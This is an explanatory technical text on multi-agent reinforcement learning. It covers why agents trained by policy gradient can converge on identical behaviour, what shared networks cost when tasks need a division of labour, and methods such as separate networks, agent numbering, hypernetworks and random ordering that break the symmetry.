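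When each agent had to pick one of two tasks, the gain for the minimum of maximums was exactly 1. Since the reward cannot exceed 1, the team with a shared network must have scored 0, so its agents always chose the same task during measurement. Yet two agents that each toss a coin choose different tasks half the time and earn 0.5 on average. The measurement probably used each agent's most likely action instead of a random draw. If so, a gain of 1 overstates how much reward a team that can randomise loses by sharing a network.

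The researchers also tested the predictions in three simulated games in which agents move around:

- **Multi-goal capture.** Two agents steer towards two goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on how close it is to that goal relative to the other. The gain was 0.21 for the minimum of maximums and 0.12 for the mean of maximums. No other combination gave a clear gain. Agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks went to one goal each.
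- **Tag.** Two chasers pursue two escapees, and a chaser's effort on an escapee is 1 once it has caught that escapee. The gain was 3.47 for the minimum of maximums, which pays only if both escapees are caught, and 1.68 for the minimum of means. For the mean of maximums it was 0.36, but the standard deviation across runs was 1.44, so this result is weak support for the prediction.
- **Football.** Two agents face a scripted opponent, and one should attend to the ball while the other blocks. The reward combined the test's operators with an ordinary football reward, which the theory does not cover. The gain was 1.76 for the minimum of maximums and 1.18 for the mean of maximums, and about zero for two combinations that should give none.

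In a further experiment, an algorithm adjusted the reward to maximize the gain. In multi-goal capture, it moved the inner operator towards the maximum and the outer operator towards the minimum, even when it started from the opposite arrangement.

These experiments give stronger support to the test's predictions about which rewards favour specialists than to its predictions about how much those rewards favour them. The theory assumes that agents can divide their effort freely, but agents in a moving world have to travel and learn how to do it.

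The gain also depends on what the agents can see. In a multi-goal capture experiment, each agent had a sensor that detected nearby teammates. As the sensor's range increased, the advantage of separate networks shrank until it vanished, because agents with the same network could now see where their teammates were and head for different goals. The reward still required a division of labour, but the agents no longer needed different networks to achieve it.

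### When identical effort is right

Some tasks reward agents for doing the same thing. Suppose two people together can lift a piano but one alone cannot. The return is 0 if nobody or only one person lifts and 1 if both do, so the second person adds more than the first. According to Krause and Golovin, a reward that depends only on the number of contributors is submodular exactly when it is concave in that number. This reward is not concave, so it is not submodular and the one-half guarantee fails. If both people stay away, neither can raise the return by going to the piano alone, so doing nothing is person-by-person optimal with a return of 0.

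Shared costs can have the same effect. Suppose ten colleagues need transport, and the firm pays for every vehicle that anyone uses. A coach costs £100, and a minibus that seats all ten costs £5. If everyone is on the coach and one person moves to the minibus, the firm's bill rises to £105, so colleagues who care only about the total bill will stay on the coach. If the passengers of each vehicle split its cost instead, each pays £10 on the coach and would switch to the minibus for £5. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues show that in such games the worst stable outcome gets worse without limit as the players care more about the group's total cost.

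Separate networks can hurt a team when its agents should all do the same thing. In one matrix game, eight agents chose among eight tasks, and the team scored only if all eight picked the same one. Specializing doesn't help here, so the predicted gain is zero, but the measured gain was −0.75 (standard deviation 0.5). Agents with separate networks took longer to agree on a task, and the researchers expect more training to close the gap.

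Many tasks fall between these extremes. In level-based foraging, a common test environment, agents collect food items on a grid, and an item of level $L$ needs $L$ equally skilled agents standing on it. Suppose there are four agents and plenty of items, all of the same level. At level 1 the agents should spread out, because they can then collect four items at once instead of one. At level 2 they should form two pairs, with both agents in a pair doing the same thing. At level 4 they must all stand on the same item to collect anything.

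## How gradient ascent moves agents onto the same trajectory

Gradient ascent on the team return can leave both searchers at site A, or keep them there for most of training, even though either could raise the return from 0.6 to 1 by moving to B. The two-site search is small enough to show how this happens.

### What the reward pays for

Suppose each agent earns 1 when it finds the prize itself and nothing when only its partner does. Agent 1's expected reward is then

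$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.$$

The slope in $p$ is 0.2 whatever agent 2 does, so both agents learn to search A and the pair finds the prize 60% of the time. The learning rule works as intended, since each agent reaches the policy that maximises its own reward. The problem is that this reward doesn't depend on what the partner has already covered.

If the agents share the team return, agent 1's slope is $0.6-q$, which turns negative once agent 2 searches A with probability above 0.6. If agent 2 always searches A, the slope is $-0.4$, twice as steep as the solo slope and in the opposite direction. A designer might also mix the two schemes, with weight $w$ on the agent's own find and $1-w$ on the team return. With the partner at A, the slope is then $0.6w-0.4$, so the agents stay together at A only if $w$ is above two thirds.

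Under a true team reward, then, the gradient pushes agents to divide the work. This does not explain why the division can take so long or not happen at all.

### Agents that start out equal

A softmax policy moves its logit, and the gradient in the logit is the slope in $p$ times $p(1-p)$. Let $x$ be agent 1's logit and $y$ agent 2's. For small steps, learning from the team return follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p(1-p)(0.6-q), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = q(1-q)(0.6-p).$$

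Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so at a learning rate of 0.1 one unit takes ten updates. (Many programs keep a separate logit for each action, which doubles all the speeds below.)

The two equations are symmetric, so agents that start with the same probability receive the same gradient at every moment and stay equal. Both converge to 0.6, a saddle point where the team earns 0.76. If one agent starts even slightly more inclined towards A, it keeps that lead and ends up at A, while its partner ends up at B.

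How long this takes depends on the size of the lead. At the saddle $p(1-p)=0.24$, and a small change in one agent's logit changes its probability by 0.24 times as much. The difference $d=x-y$ therefore obeys

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = 0.24^2\,d = 0.0576\,d,$$

so it doubles about every 12 units. A difference of 0.01 needs about 80 units to reach 1, and even then one agent searches A 71% of the time and the other 48%.

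Random sampling can create the initial difference between the agents. Each agent draws its own action, so two equal agents at the saddle go to different sites in 48% of episodes. When they do, they always find the prize, and the update makes each agent more likely to return to the site it chose. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a baseline of 0.76, each such episode changes the difference between their logits by 0.024 in a random direction. These changes partly cancel, but the exponential growth amplifies whatever remains, and the typical difference reaches 1 after roughly 300 episodes.

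The saddle therefore only delays agents with separate networks. Two agents that must run one shared network on identical observations cannot escape it, because every update moves both of them together.

### Agents that have already learned alone

The delay is much longer if each agent has first learned the search on its own. Solo training makes it nearly certain of A, and $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. Suppose both agents search A with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and training switches to the team return. The slope is about $-0.4$, as strong as it ever gets, but the logits move at a speed of only $0.4\varepsilon$. The probability of trying B grows as

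$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} \approx 0.4\,\varepsilon^2,$$

which gives an escape time of about $1/(0.4\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 250 units, or 2,500 updates at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Probability of A after solo training | Solo training needed, from 0.5 | Time for the pair to fall back to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 124 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 541 | 255 |
| 0.999 | 5,064 | 2,531 |

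Undoing long solo training takes about half as long as the training did. For most of that time the pair's return barely changes, so someone watching the learning curve could easily conclude that the agents had converged.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2022) describes the general problem. Under softmax, the gradient is zero at every joint policy in which all agents act with certainty, even if some agent could gain by switching. A softmax policy never reaches such a point, but it can stay close to one for a long time. The paper's bound on the learning time contains a factor $1/c$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that any agent gives to its best replies at any time during training. When two agents each choose A with 99% probability, the best reply is B, so $c$ is at most 0.01.

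The agents also see little evidence that B is worth visiting. An agent that chooses A with 99% probability makes no visits to B in about 60% of batches of 50 episodes. While both agents stay at A, their updates are small and average out to zero, so the useful signal comes from the rare episodes in which one of them tries B.

Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, measured a related stall in a single agent bidding in repeated auctions, where bids below a threshold won nothing. All three runs of an actor-critic with a learning rate of $10^{-8}$ improved substantially, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training. Once the policy bid too low to win, its bids rarely produced an outcome that could correct it. Limiting the size of each update prevented the collapse for REINFORCE at every setting they tried, but some actor-critic runs still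 failed.

To counter the vanishing gradient, Zhang and colleagues propose a *log barrier*, which penalises near-certainty by adding to the objective a small multiple $\lambda$ of the logarithm of every action's probability. In the two-site search, the barrier adds $\lambda(1-2p)$ to the gradient in the logit, and this term does not vanish near certainty. With $\lambda = 0.003$, the value in their experiment, a pair at 0.999 falls back to 0.9 in about 700 time units instead of about 2,500. However, the barrier also keeps the agents from becoming fully certain after they split up, so the pair earns about 0.994 instead of 1. Because it treats both agents alike, it cannot separate agents that are exactly equal.

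### A faster rule that can commit too early

Dropping the factor $p(1-p)$ also speeds up the escape. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) reports that softmax policy gradient adapts poorly when its environment changes, and fixes this with a one-line change that skips the gradient through the softmax. An agent's environment changes in this way when its partner is still learning. With the fix, the logit in the two-site search moves at a speed of $0.6-q$. Two agents that each choose A with 99% probability return to 90% after about 7 units of time instead of 255.

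The *natural policy gradient* rescales each step according to how much the step changes the policy, and widely used algorithms such as PPO build on it. With exact gradients, it gives the same equation here. But learners estimate the gradient from sampled actions, and the rescaling then creates a different problem. A natural-gradient learner divides the reward of a sampled action by that action's probability, so its steps do not shrink as it becomes certain.

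Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested this with one agent and two actions, worth 1 and 0. They set the baseline to $-1$, so even the worthless action counted as a gain of 1 and became more likely whenever the agent tried it. At three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 runs out of 100 settled on the worthless action. They called a policy *committal* when it quickly comes to favour whatever it has already tried. They also compared two baselines that produced equally noisy gradients. Some runs with the low baseline settled on a second-best action, while every run with the high baseline reached the best one. A high baseline makes an action less likely after a disappointing outcome, so the agent keeps trying others.

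*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines the *committal rate* as how fast a policy becomes certain of an action if it samples that action every time. Suppose the agent keeps drawing A and always receives 1. Under plain softmax policy gradient, the chance of drawing anything else shrinks like $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. The sum of $1/t$ over all updates is infinite, so the agent is bound to try B again eventually. Under the natural gradient, the chance shrinks exponentially and its sum is finite, so the agent has a positive probability of never trying B again. The paper proves that the natural gradient can settle permanently on any action, including the worst, and that any learner without outside information about which action is best faces the same trade-off between speed and certainty of success. The proofs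 assume that each action's reward is free of noise.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's own expected reward as a baseline can make the natural gradient converge to the best policy. For plain softmax policy gradient, *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence to the best action at any constant learning rate, however large. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same expected reward. The researchers believe the method also works when there are ties, but they have not proved it.

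### One agent, several equally good choices

Ties matter for teams because a team often has several trajectories that would be equally good for one agent. Suppose a lone agent has two actions, A and B, that both always earn 1, and it learns without a baseline. Each sampled update makes the action just tried more likely. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, the logit of $p$ rises by $\eta(1-p)$ after A and falls by $\eta p$ after B, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The expected gradient is zero, but in individual runs the logit follows a random walk. Its steps shrink as the policy nears certainty, so the agent leaves even odds quickly and returns slowly.

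Starting from even odds, an agent takes about $24/\eta^2$ updates on average to put 90% probability on one action, or 2,400 at a learning rate of 0.1. Reaching 99% takes about ten times as long. A baseline of exactly 1 would stop the walk, because the return would always equal it. If the returns vary, as they do when the location of a prize is random, no fixed baseline can remove all the noise.

The drift is stronger when the agent also has bad options. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a problem with two nearly equal good actions and many poor ones. Gradient ascent changes an action's logit in proportion to the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. Suppose that two actions worth 1 have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and the rest are worth 0. The average is 0.5, so the two logits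 rise in proportion to 0.15 and 0.10. The more likely action's lead grows, although its reward is no higher. By the time the poor actions have almost no probability, one of the two good actions has nearly all of it. In Lattimore's words, policy gradient "picks a winner" at random unless the learning rate is very small.

Lattimore proves that if two good actions differ in value by $\Delta$, a learning rate well above $\Delta^2$ can, with a fixed positive probability, leave the agent on the worse one for a very long time. The proof needs a number of actions that grows with the logarithm of the training length, and simulations with three actions suggest that the effect needs more than three. The proof uses a continuous approximation of the algorithm, but simulations of the ordinary version behave the same way. Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*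 (2026) shows that a similarly small learning rate is sufficient in the ordinary version.

If two agents learn this way separately, with two equally good sites to choose from, they end up at the same site half the time. A team reward changes the odds, but less than one might expect early in training. Suppose there are two sites worth 1 each and many empty ones, and two agents share a coverage reward. Let $g$ be the fraction of the time that each agent currently spends at the two good sites, and suppose that both agents lean slightly towards the same one. Two effects compete. Each agent's more likely site receives a bigger push, as in Lattimore's problem, but the partner's visits make that site less valuable. For a small common lean, the two effects combine into a growth rate of

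$$\frac{g}{2}\Big[(1-g)\big(1-\tfrac{g}{2}\big) - \tfrac{g}{2}\Big].$$

This is positive until $g$ reaches $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59. So the exact gradient of the team return can move both agents towards the same site early in training, because they visit the good sites too rarely for overlap to reduce the return much. Starting from uniform choice, a small common lean grows nearly fivefold over this period with 20 sites and nearly 300-fold with 1,000. Any difference between the two agents' leans grows faster still, so agents that start with unrelated leans usually still separate. But agents that start with nearly the same lean can become almost certain to choose the same site before the gradient stops pushing them together, and by then the vanishing gradient slows their separation.

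### From single choices to whole trajectories

Small preferences matter more when a trajectory contains many choices. Suppose two agents each make ten choices between two options, and both favour the same option every time.

| Probability of the favoured option at each step | An agent follows the favoured trajectory | Both agents follow the same trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.14% |
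| 0.9 | 35% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% |

At 60%, the agents still hardly ever follow the same trajectory. Going from 90% to 99% looks like a small change at any single step, but it takes the agents from mostly different trajectories to mostly identical ones.

REINFORCE also credits every choice in an episode with the same return. If each choice had a 50% chance, one success with a return of 1, no baseline and a learning rate of 0.1 makes each choice only 2.5% more likely, but it makes a ten-step trajectory 28% more likely and a fifty-step trajectory about 3.4 times as likely. A few early successes can therefore concentrate learning on trajectories close to the ones the agent tried first.

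Practice can strengthen a preference that began by chance. An agent that takes one of two routes 60% of the time gets one and a half times as much practice on it as on the other. If both routes need skill, the agent soon earns more on the route it has practised more, and the gradient then favours that route because its return is higher.

Policy gradient can keep two separate agents on the same trajectory even when it follows the true team return. Suppose that searching takes skill in the two-site problem. Both agents find a prize at A 90% of the time when it is there, which is the most their sensors allow. They have had little practice at B and find a prize there only 10% of the time. With both at A, the team's expected return is $0.6 \times 0.99 = 0.594$. If agent 2 moves to B, the return falls to $0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58$, so the gradient sends it back to A, where it gets no practice at B. If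 agent 2 learned to search B as well as A, the return would be 0.90, but small changes towards dividing the work lower the return before they raise it.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Several theorems show that, under certain conditions, agents who follow their own policy gradients reach an equilibrium in *Markov potential games*. These are games played over many steps in which the change in one function, the potential, equals the gain or loss of any agent that changes its policy alone. Teams whose agents share a reward and see the full state are a special case, with the team return as the potential.

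*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman et al., 2021) proves that if all agents run policy gradient independently and simultaneously, the team comes within $\epsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, or $1/\epsilon^6$ with sampled gradients. The agents adjust their action probabilities directly rather than through a softmax, whose gradient vanishes as a policy nears certainty. In the sampled version, each agent also picks a random action a small fraction of the time.

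The proof relies on a single-agent result. If the other agents' policies stay fixed and the learner visits every state often enough, its return has no suboptimal local maxima, so a policy with zero gradient is a best reply. When no agent's gradient offers any improvement, their policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. The bound on training time grows with the square of a coefficient that measures how unevenly learning covers the states. In the skilled search, an agent that stays at A never practises at B, so the coefficient is infinite and the bound no longer limits training time.

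For softmax policies, Zhang and colleagues prove convergence to an equilibrium under the further assumption that the points with zero gradient are isolated from one another. In their test, a two-player game with a shared reward, agents that started by choosing actions uniformly at random could still spend a long time at a poor policy. With exact gradients, natural gradient ascent stalled from about update 100 to update 400, even though at least one player could have gained by changing its policy.

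Even when the theorems apply, they guarantee only that the learners reach an equilibrium, which, as Leonardos and colleagues note, need not have the highest value of the potential. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, measure the shortfall with the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of what the agents earn together to the most they could earn. This ratio is 0.76 at the saddle in the two-site search, but almost every starting point leads to the optimum instead. It is 0.5 when two agents meet at the station, and this equilibrium does attract learners. If both agents start with a probability below one third of going to the park, gradient ascent leads them to the station and keeps them there.

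Updating the agents one after another does not remove the limitation. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026) note in *Bridging MARL to SARL* that such methods are guaranteed in theory to reach only a Nash equilibrium, which may be a poor one. They instead train the whole team as a single agent, but note that with deep neural networks even a single agent is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

Separate policies reach the optimum in problems as simple as the two-site search. Fu and colleagues study the XOR game, a version of the search in which the team earns 1 if two agents choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. They prove that policy gradient converges to one of the two optimal arrangements when the agents have separate policies, but cannot when they share a single policy. They also found that individual or agent-specific policies improved a strong policy-gradient method in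 many scenarios of the video game StarCraft and of a football simulator.

The multi-goal capture experiments of Amir and colleagues support the same conclusion. The shared network is therefore a more likely cause of identical behaviour than the gradient itself, at least when the agents learn from the team return from the start.

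## Identical networks and the need to break symmetry

Most teams share one network anyway, because every agent's experience then trains the same weights, and the number of weights doesn't grow with the team. With ten agents, the shared network gets ten times as much data as each separate network would get. Sharing helps most when the agents should all behave alike. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) trained teams on a game that rewards identical actions. Sixteen agents with one network solved it, while sixteen with separate networks learned almost nothing in the same number of training steps.

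Sharing one network limits how agents can differ. The network computes a fixed function from its input to action probabilities, so two agents that feed it the same observation get the same probabilities. They may still draw different actions, but only by chance. Training can't make their probabilities differ either, because every update changes the network for both agents.

### What a shared policy can earn

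The XOR game, which pays 1 if two agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise, shows the loss in its simplest form. If both agents choose the first action with probability $\alpha$, the expected return is

$$2\alpha(1-\alpha) = \tfrac12 - 2\big(\alpha-\tfrac12\big)^2 \le \tfrac12.$$

Fu and colleagues point out that no shared policy is optimal, because separate policies can earn 1. A larger network or longer training makes no difference. The agents do even worse if they stop randomising after training and each takes its most likely action, because identical agents then always choose the same action. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, ran seven existing methods on the game. Six earned 0.5 when the agents drew their actions at random and 0 when they took their most likely actions. Only the Multi-Agent Transformer, whose agents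 choose one after another and see the earlier choices, won every time.

As the team grows, the best shared policy can earn an exponentially smaller share of the optimal reward. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, discuss an example by Kuba and colleagues in which an even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. If all agents share a policy that chooses 1 with probability $\alpha$, each of the two winning arrangements has probability $[\alpha(1-\alpha)]^{n/2}$, which is at most $1/2^n$. The best shared policy therefore earns $2/2^n$ of the optimum, which is half for two agents and about 0.2% for ten.

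This reward is unusually harsh because a single wrong choice leaves the team with no reward. In the coverage problem with as many agents as sites, a shared policy that chooses sites uniformly at random still collects about 63% of the value.

### When the observations already differ

Sharing a network need not reduce the team's reward if the agents' observations distinguish them. Chen, Li and Zhang define a class of problems in which the agents are interchangeable and each sees the whole state from its own point of view. In their main example, several agents must cover an equal number of landmarks. Each agent observes its own position and the relative positions of the other agents and the landmarks. An agent on the left and one on the right therefore feed different inputs to the same network, which can send them to different landmarks. The paper proves that in such problems the best shared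 policy earns as much reward as the best set of separate policies.

The proof must exclude the case where two agents have identical observations, which the paper's definition allows. Two agents at the same place with the same velocity, for example, get identical action probabilities from a shared network. The XOR game fits the definition when both agents have the same trivial state, yet its best shared policy earns only half the optimum. Identical observations are rare in simulators that start the agents at random positions, which helps explain why shared networks do well on many standard tests. Nearly identical observations can still cause trouble, since a network usually gives similar probabilities for similar inputs.

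### A shared optimum that no single agent can improve

For problems where the observations don't separate the agents, *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) partly answers how good the best shared policy is. It considers games in which all players receive the same payoff and some players are interchangeable. If the interchangeable players share a policy, and no small change that they all make together raises the payoff, then no single player can raise it by changing its own policy, however much.

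The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the shared policy is a local optimum, but one agent could raise the return by switching to some action $a$. If all $n$ agents instead shift a small probability $\varepsilon$ to $a$, the chance that exactly one agent's action changes is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more change is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$ the single changes dominate, and by assumption they raise the return on average, so the shared policy is not a local optimum.

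The two-site search is consistent with the theorem. Its best shared policy is $p = q = 0.6$, where neither agent can change the return of 0.76 by changing its policy alone. At a shared probability of 0.7, one agent can raise the return from 0.75 to 0.82 by always searching B, but 0.7 is not a shared optimum, because moving both agents to 0.69 raises the return slightly.

If the agents on a team share one network and have reached a shared optimum, the theorem implies that giving one agent its own copy of the network and training only that copy further won't improve the team. At least two agents have to change for the team to do better.

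A shared optimum may be unstable once two agents differ even slightly. In the two-site search, the shared optimum is the saddle point that delayed the separate learners, and the return rises as soon as one agent searches A a little more and the other a little less. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate games, a shared optimum is a local optimum for agents that are free to differ if and only if it is deterministic. Degenerate games include those where randomising makes no difference to the payoff.

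A deterministic optimum for a shared policy can be stable even when a better arrangement exists. In one example, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose $a$, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$, and nothing otherwise. If identical robots aim for the second arrangement, their best policy is to choose $b$ a tenth of the time and $c$ the rest, which succeeds in only 39% of attempts. Always choosing $a$ is better, and no small change by any group of robots improves on it.

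To see how often the best shared policy is unstable, the researchers generated games with random payoffs for two to five players with two to five actions each. The best shared policy they found was randomised, and so unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. Real tasks do not have random payoffs, so these figures show only that instability is not a rare exception. In games built so that all players should match each other's actions, the best shared policy was always deterministic.

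### Separate networks

The most direct remedy is to give each agent its own network. Fu and colleagues proved that policy gradient then solves the XOR game, because every suboptimal joint policy has a better one nearby or is at a saddle point that noisy updates escape.

They also tested Bridge, a version of the game that takes place over time. Two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge, and each must reach the other's starting point. At every step, each agent receives a penalty that grows with its distance from its goal. One of them has to step aside to let the other pass, and if both do the same thing, they block each other. Separate networks reached the optimal return of −0.48, and a shared network got −0.64.

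The advantage of separate networks is less clear in larger tasks. In the StarCraft tests, a team of units fights computer-controlled enemies. The table includes plain shared networks, separate networks, and a shared network that also receives each agent's number as an input.

| StarCraft map | Shared | Shared, with agent number | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 35.3% | 89.1% | 44.4% |
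| 10 marines against 11 | 86.5% | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 79.9% | 88.3% | 11.4% |
| MMM2 (10 mixed units against 12) | 92.3% | 90.6% | 13.0% |

The figures are median win rates over six runs. Separate networks beat the plain shared network on only three of the ten maps, and never by more than ten points. Fu and colleagues blame the size of the model, because a team of ten has ten times as many weights to train and each network trains on only a tenth of the data.

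In simulated football, separate networks beat a shared network that took agent numbers as input by 10 to 13 points in three of six scenarios, tied in two and lost by about 6 points in one. The paper recommends always including agent-specific information in the input, and trying separate networks if the team is small.

### Telling the network which agent it is

An agent's number is usually encoded as a string of zeros with a single one in the agent's position. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that adding the agent's identity to each observation is enough in principle, including for agents with quite different jobs. No two agents then ever have the same observation, so a single policy can contain every agent's best policy. But the proof concerns what one network can represent and doesn't guarantee that gradient ascent will find it.

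Tessera and colleagues tested this with two small games, one rewarding the agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same action. Each episode had ten steps, and the agents could see everyone's past actions. All the teams learned by REINFORCE.

| Agents | Different actions: shared | with number | separate | Same action: shared | with number | separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
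| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

Numbering the agents helped a little when they had to act differently and hurt when they had to act alike. Numbering looks much better in the StarCraft results, so its value depends on the task.

The researchers attribute the failure to *gradient conflict*, in which the updates that suit different agents push the same weights in opposite directions. The two-site search shows this on a small scale. Let agent 1's logit be $u+v$ and agent 2's be $u-v$, so that $u$ is the common weight and $v$ is the weight on identity. Suppose agent 1 searches A with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.4. The team gradient pushes agent 1's logit up by 0.032 and agent 2's down by 0.048. The gradient on the common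 weight is the sum of these, −0.016, because the two pushes mostly cancel. The gradient on the identity weight is their difference, 0.080, so the agents' policies keep moving apart.

This toy model reserves one weight for identity, but most weights in an ordinary network process the observation and the identity together, and there the cancelling of gradients does harm. Tessera and colleagues tested this by hiding the observations and giving the network only the agent numbers. The network became better at choosing different actions, and the agents' gradients went from partly opposed to nearly independent. Hiding the observations doesn't solve the problem for tasks that depend on them.

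Their own method, HyperMARL, keeps both inputs but separates them. A *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the weights of another network, takes only the agent's identity $e_i$ and produces the weights $\theta_i$ of that agent's policy. The policy then takes only the observation. The hypernetwork's weights $\psi$ are common to all agents, and their gradient is

$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_i \nabla_\psi h_\psi(e_i)\;\nabla_{\theta_i} J,$$

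where $h_\psi$ is the hypernetwork. The second factor is agent $i$'s ordinary policy gradient, which averages the noise of that agent's episodes before anything mixes with the other agents' updates. The first factor depends only on identity and contains no noise from the episodes.

On a task where four agents must go to different places, HyperMARL matched separate networks, while a shared network given each agent's number did poorly. In a simulated humanoid body with 17 agents, HyperMARL scored 6,544 and the shared network scored 566. Separate networks scored 6,188, about level with HyperMARL given the overlapping confidence intervals. All the methods scored similarly on three easier bodies. For a small team, the hypernetwork has more weights than separate networks would, but its total hardly grows as agents are added.

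Other methods share parameters selectively. *GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies "futile neurons", whose updates from different agents cancel out. It makes several copies of each such neuron and assigns each copy to a group of agents whose gradients agree, so agents in a group still pool their data. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) groups whole agents, so that only similar agents share a network. In its test problem, agents had to reach the landmark of their own colour without seeing which colour they were. A single network could do the task when it was given each agent's number, but fitting many different policies into the same weights became a bottleneck.

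*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that agents can share a network only if their observations and actions have the same format. Developers can pad shorter lists with dummy entries, but that doesn't work for every kind of agent.

Even a weak identity signal can determine whether a team coordinates. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that shared one network to walk to a goal on a grid. They used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action instead of a policy. Small, uncrowded teams coordinated reliably, but without the numbers identifying each agent, the agents became interchangeable and the coordinated regime did not appear.

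### Choosing in order

Agents can also break symmetry by acting one after another within each step. In the XOR game, agent 1 picks an action, and agent 2 sees it and picks the other one. The joint policy is $\pi(a_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid a_1)$ instead of a product of independent policies, and both agents can use the same network because agent 2 receives $a_1$ as an extra input.

An ordered team can also keep several conventions in use. Fu and colleagues show this in a game with four agents and four actions, where the team wins only if every agent chooses a different action. Of the 256 joint actions, 24 win. Separate networks always settled on one of the 24, while the ordered policy learned all of them. Both teams win every time, so ordering doesn't raise the return, but it lets agents adjust to what earlier agents do. In Bridge, however, the ordered policy settled on a single convention when the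 researchers trained it only on complete sequences of choices, without the shorter beginnings of those sequences.

In StarCraft, two marines that chose their actions in order learned to take turns shooting at an enemy that walks towards whoever hit it last, so it went back and forth between them until it died. Fu and colleagues never saw this with agents that choose independently. They present it as an example of close coordination and give no win rates to show that choosing in order helps in general.

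When agents act in sequence, the last of $n$ agents must wait for all the others, and each choice must be communicated to every later agent. The agents also need an order, which a developer can set in advance by numbering them. But if the agents are truly identical, Patil and colleagues argue, agreeing on who goes first is the same problem as agreeing on who does what.

### Random numbers at run time

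Identical agents can use random draws to put themselves in order. Patil and colleagues trace the idea to distributed computing, where Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical, anonymous processors cannot break symmetry by any deterministic procedure. The agents must also see one another's draws, because two private coin tosses earn only 0.5 in the XOR game. In the two-site search, each agent could draw a number and broadcast it, and the agent with the higher number would search A. Both agents follow the same rule, and the team always finds the prize.

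Their theorem concerns $n$ identical players who must choose $n$ different actions. If each player generates and broadcasts $k$ random bits, the best chance of success equals the chance that the players can agree on an order, which is the chance that all their bit strings differ:

$$\frac{2^k(2^k-1)\cdots(2^k-n+1)}{2^{nk}}.$$

If the strings all differ, the players sort them and each takes the action that matches its string's rank. If two players have the same string, nothing distinguishes them, and the round counts as lost in the proof. With ten-bit strings, two players succeed 99.9% of the time and eight players about 97%.

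The formula counts every tie as a loss, which assumes that the players have no private randomness left. With one broadcast bit, it gives two players a 50% chance of success, but they reach 75% if they toss private coins after a tie. The difference shrinks toward zero as the strings get longer, so the practical lesson still holds.

In their network, Diamond Attention, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 at every step and broadcasts it. The network uses *attention*, a mechanism that computes how much weight to give each item in a list, here the teammates and the tasks. Each agent ignores teammates with lower numbers but still sees every task, so the agent with the highest number considers only the tasks, while the agent with the lowest also considers all its teammates. Since attention works on lists of any length, the same network can run in teams of different sizes.

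| Test | Diamond Attention | Same network without the random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, two agents | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| XOR with three actions, trained on two agents, run with three | 0.0 | 0.22 |
| StarCraft, training map | 83.2% | 100% |
| StarCraft, larger map without further training | 49.7% | 0% |

The XOR figures are for agents that draw their actions at random. The ranking solves the two-agent game completely, and also the three-agent game when the network trains on three agents. But a network trained with two agents and three actions failed every time with three agents, which is worse than choosing at random. Two agents have only a first and a second rank, so the network probably never learned what the third agent should do.

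The method did transfer between team sizes in two simulated movement tasks, one where agents had to spread out over landmarks and one where they collected food that reappeared at random places. The network trained with four agents and performed well with anywhere from two to eight. On the food task, though, the version without the ranking did about as well. Agents in different places already have different observations there, so that transfer comes from the attention mechanism and not from the random numbers.

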